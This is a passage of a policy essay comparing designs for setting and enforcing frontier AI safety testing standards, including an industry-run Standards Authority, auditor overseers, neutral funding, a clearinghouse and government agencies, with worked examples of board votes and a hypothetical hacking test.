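The federal plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The industry was divided too. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

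On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for outside auditors, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the federal testing centre.

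Five days after the report, the same three companies signed the White House Accord, which commits them to work on shared standards. The Authority would be an obvious place to write those standards.

Competitors who agree to delay their products can break antitrust law, so the companies would risk antitrust claims if they left out the government. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from such claims. CAISI would approve the body's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed them. This would restore some government supervision.

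The public would lose more. The SEC can rewrite a bad FINRA rule, and a brokerage firm can hardly do business outside FINRA, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out. Nobody has announced how the Authority would enforce its standards, and a company that disliked one could presumably leave. In construction, reserved seats gave home builders four of 11 votes on some committees, but government officials still held the final vote. The Authority, as reported, has no final vote by government officials.

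In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues that they must not replace public oversight. He also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. His argument applies even more to the Standards Authority than to Hassabis's plan, which at least included a federal overseer.

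Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He supports guardrails but objects to who would write them. Federal supervision wouldn't necessarily satisfy him, because under Thomas's version foreign developers would have to follow the rules in the United States without a vote on them.

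The cost of testing is probably a smaller threat to competitors than it sounds, because it would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The choice of which models to cover matters more, and Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency because established developers could otherwise set the boundary to suit themselves. Deciding which harms to cover is just as important. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The ICC's Board had that kind of power over the energy code and used it to keep electric-ready wiring out of the main text, regardless of what the committees wanted.

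### A hypothetical board vote

Suppose an AI standards body has an 11-seat board with six independent members and five from developers, which is close to FINRA's ratio. The staff propose raising the spending limit on a hacking test from $100 to $500 a run, which needs six votes to pass. The higher limit would make some models look more dangerous, so their developers would face extra duties.

If all five developers vote no, all six independent members have to vote yes. If each has an 80% chance of supporting the proposal, and they make up their minds separately, it passes only 26% of the time. Moving a few seats makes a large difference:

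| Independent seats | Developer seats | Chance of approval if every developer votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 4 | 58% |
| 8 | 3 | 80% |

Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, which on this board means seven seats to four. He also expects developers to disagree among themselves, because almost any rule burdens some of them more than others. The higher limit's chance of passing would rise from 26% to 66% if one of the five developers on the original board supported it.

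How independent members are chosen may matter more than how many there are. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate needs majority support from both the sitting independent members and the industry members. He wants people whom industry respects, but the rule also lets developers reject anyone they expect to be strict. If their veto lowered each independent member's chance of supporting the higher limit from 80% to 60%, the seven-to-four board would approve it 16% of the time. The supervising agency could also veto a candidate, but it couldn't appoint a stricter one.

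### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave audits to private firms under a government-approved overseer. Their model for the overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees, so a company can't cut its funding after a harsh audit. Its inspectors re-examine some of each large accounting firm's audits every year.

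An overseer of frontier AI audits could check a much larger share of the work. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if each were audited once or twice a year, the overseer might be able to review every audit. This would protect well against false passing reports like those in New Orleans. It would also help with bad judgement, provided the overseer could see the same confidential evidence as the auditor.

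The overseer would need enough power to control auditors. New Zealand had a national authority above its private certifiers, but the investigators of its leaking houses concluded that the authority was too weak. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill, would let CAISI license auditors and revoke their licences. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* names vetting by such licensed auditors and vetting by CAISI itself as the two strongest ways to check models before release. The Standards Authority would instead set auditors' qualifications on its own, so the developers behind it would have a say in who was qualified to audit them.

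Supervising auditors doesn't settle what they should measure. An auditor could correctly run a test that is easy to pass, and the overseer would find nothing wrong with the audit.

### Different money for different jobs

Three researchers with experience of government and internet policy would keep developers' money away from the rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, divide the work into three parts:

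- **Specifications.** A body with no industry money defines what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure.** Developers pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of public service test the models. One example pairs RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which knows civil rights.

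Under the proposal, no organisation could take developers' money and also define what a safe model is. This would prevent a conflict of interest like the one the Building Research Establishment had before the Grenfell fire.

Specifications and infrastructure may be hard to separate, though. Whoever builds a simulated network decides how realistic its defences are, and a developer-funded network with unusually good defences would produce reassuring results. The specification would have to cover such details, so writing it would require people who understand them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that companies employ more and more of those people. They suggest that developers lend staff to build the infrastructure while scholarships and stable careers produce a separate profession of evaluators, but they don't say who would provide the neutral funding.

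The proposed rule on access would improve on the current pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers would commit funding and access for several years in one agreement, including access to models they use only internally. They couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access, so an evaluator could publish a harsh report without worrying about being invited back the next year.

Nguyen and colleagues also plan for findings that are too dangerous to publish. The public would get ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and people with security clearance would get the details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels of access set at the start, because governments tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. They also point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies.

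Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. This would improve on the ICC's committees, which guarantee no seats to the people who will live in the buildings, but many of the people a model might harm live in countries that wouldn't get a reserved seat.

No part of the plan makes a specification binding. Landwehr's building code for medical software also had expert authors, but no body to maintain it and no government to adopt it. Nguyen and colleagues want a small coalition to give the White House a fuller design. That is a sensible first step, but it leaves adoption to politicians who have already let one plan stall.

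### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse collects material from many sources and shares it, while others decide what to do with it. For AI, it could keep tests, methods and results in one place. It wouldn't require a new regulator or much legal authority, and it would help smaller developers and state governments that can't afford to build their own tests.

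A public clearinghouse might have made a difference before the Grenfell fire. If the British government had published the result of its confidential 2001 panel test in one, designers could have read it 16 years before the fire.

But the clearinghouse would have needed a right to the result, since the government chose not to share it. If developers contribute only the results they choose, the collection will have the same bias as today's published evaluations. The most useful rule would be to register every evaluation before it starts, so that people could at least see when a result was missing. Secret test questions would need separate protection, because one leak from a shared collection could spoil tests for every evaluator that used them.

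### A government agency as author

A government could also write the tests itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that others can contribute to standards but the government must have the final authority to set and enforce them, partly because developers have backed away from earlier safety commitments. The public seems to want something like this. 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, according to a figure cited by Lawfare, a legal affairs publication.

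The proposals differ widely on what the agency could do if a model tested badly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's plan makes testing by CAISI compulsory but doesn't let CAISI stop a release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

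That deadline could let models be released untested if CAISI is short of staff. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each needs three weeks to test a model, and the deadline is 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams can finish only three in time, and the other two are released untested. Dade County's inspectors were also rushed, but they approved the houses. A rule that held each release until CAISI finished would prevent untested releases, but could cause long queues like those at England's new regulator for high-rise buildings.

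CAISI hasn't been very stable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. Thomas argues that a president can now remove the leaders of any federal agency at will, so he would prefer a private board that the president can't dismiss. But a federal supervisor would still have to approve the board's rules, and a president who wanted weak standards could appoint a supervisor who refused strict ones.

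Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the EU set up a taskforce on evaluation standards within the bodies created by its AI Act. The taskforce's standards could inform the AI Office, which has the power to act on a bad result. This would give public bodies a more direct role than if the EU waited for Europe's private standards organisations.

Grenfell is also a warning about this approach, because the British government itself wrote the unclear guidance on outside walls. A public body that writes standards has no product to sell, but it may have reasons to avoid admitting a mistake.

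The same body doesn't have to write every test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin School, considers tests that governments write themselves, write with contractors or fund through grants, and tests that AI companies write. It bases the choice largely on conflicts of interest and on the skills and information a test requires. A government laboratory would probably suit a test involving the details of a biological weapon, since few others should see the questions. A university with a grant could write a test of whether a model gives reliable medical advice. Developers are well placed to write tests of behaviour during training because they understand the training best. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, so someone else should set the threshold.

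### One hacking test under each design

Suppose someone proposes a successor to Zero Energy, the British government's simulated company network. In the new test, a model gets 20 attempts to break in, each with up to $500 of computing, while a live security team defends the network. If the model succeeds more than twice, an outsider must test its safeguards before release. A new model succeeds three times, and its developer appeals, claiming that a setup error gave the model too much initial access, as one did in the real Zero Energy test.

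This hypothetical case shows how much the proposals leave open. "Probably" marks an inference from a proposal's other terms.

| Design | Drafts the test | Sets the limit of two | Makes it binding | Runs it | Hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's industry body | Its staff, with developers at first | Probably its board | Nobody at first, a federal requirement later | The body, with federal agencies | Not specified |
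| Standards Authority | The Authority | Probably the Authority | Members' own agreement | Undecided | Not announced |
| Overseer of auditors | Probably auditors or developers | Left to a law or the developer's framework | A law, if one requires audits | A private auditor | Probably the overseer |
| Separate funding | The neutrally funded body | Probably the same body | Left to government | Public-interest evaluators | Not specified |
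| Clearinghouse | Anyone who contributes | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone who chooses to | Nobody |
| Government agency | The agency, perhaps with contractors | The agency or the legislature | A law | The agency | Probably the agency, then a court |

The limit of two is the most political part of the test, and in most of these designs an appointed body would set it. A legislature could choose the limit itself and let the agency handle the rest. It could also attach its own limit to a test from the industry body or the neutrally funded body, as long as the drafters reported the number of successes rather than just a pass or fail.

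The appeals process is the least developed part of these proposals. For an industry body, Thomas would let a developer appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. Rival developers on the board would then help decide whether a competitor could release its model. They might want to delay the release, or be lenient because they expected to make the same argument themselves later, so developers with a stake in the outcome should probably not take part in the decision.

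A court would be more independent but might not rule until the model was off the market. The quickest way to settle a dispute about a setup error is to correct the error and rerun the test. At $500 an attempt, 20 more attempts would cost at most $10,000 in computing, far less than a lawsuit.

The rules would have to cap the number of reruns, though. A model with a true break-in rate of 20% has about a 21% chance of staying within the limit in any one round of 20 attempts. If its developer could keep appealing and count only the best of five rounds, the chance would rise to about 68%.
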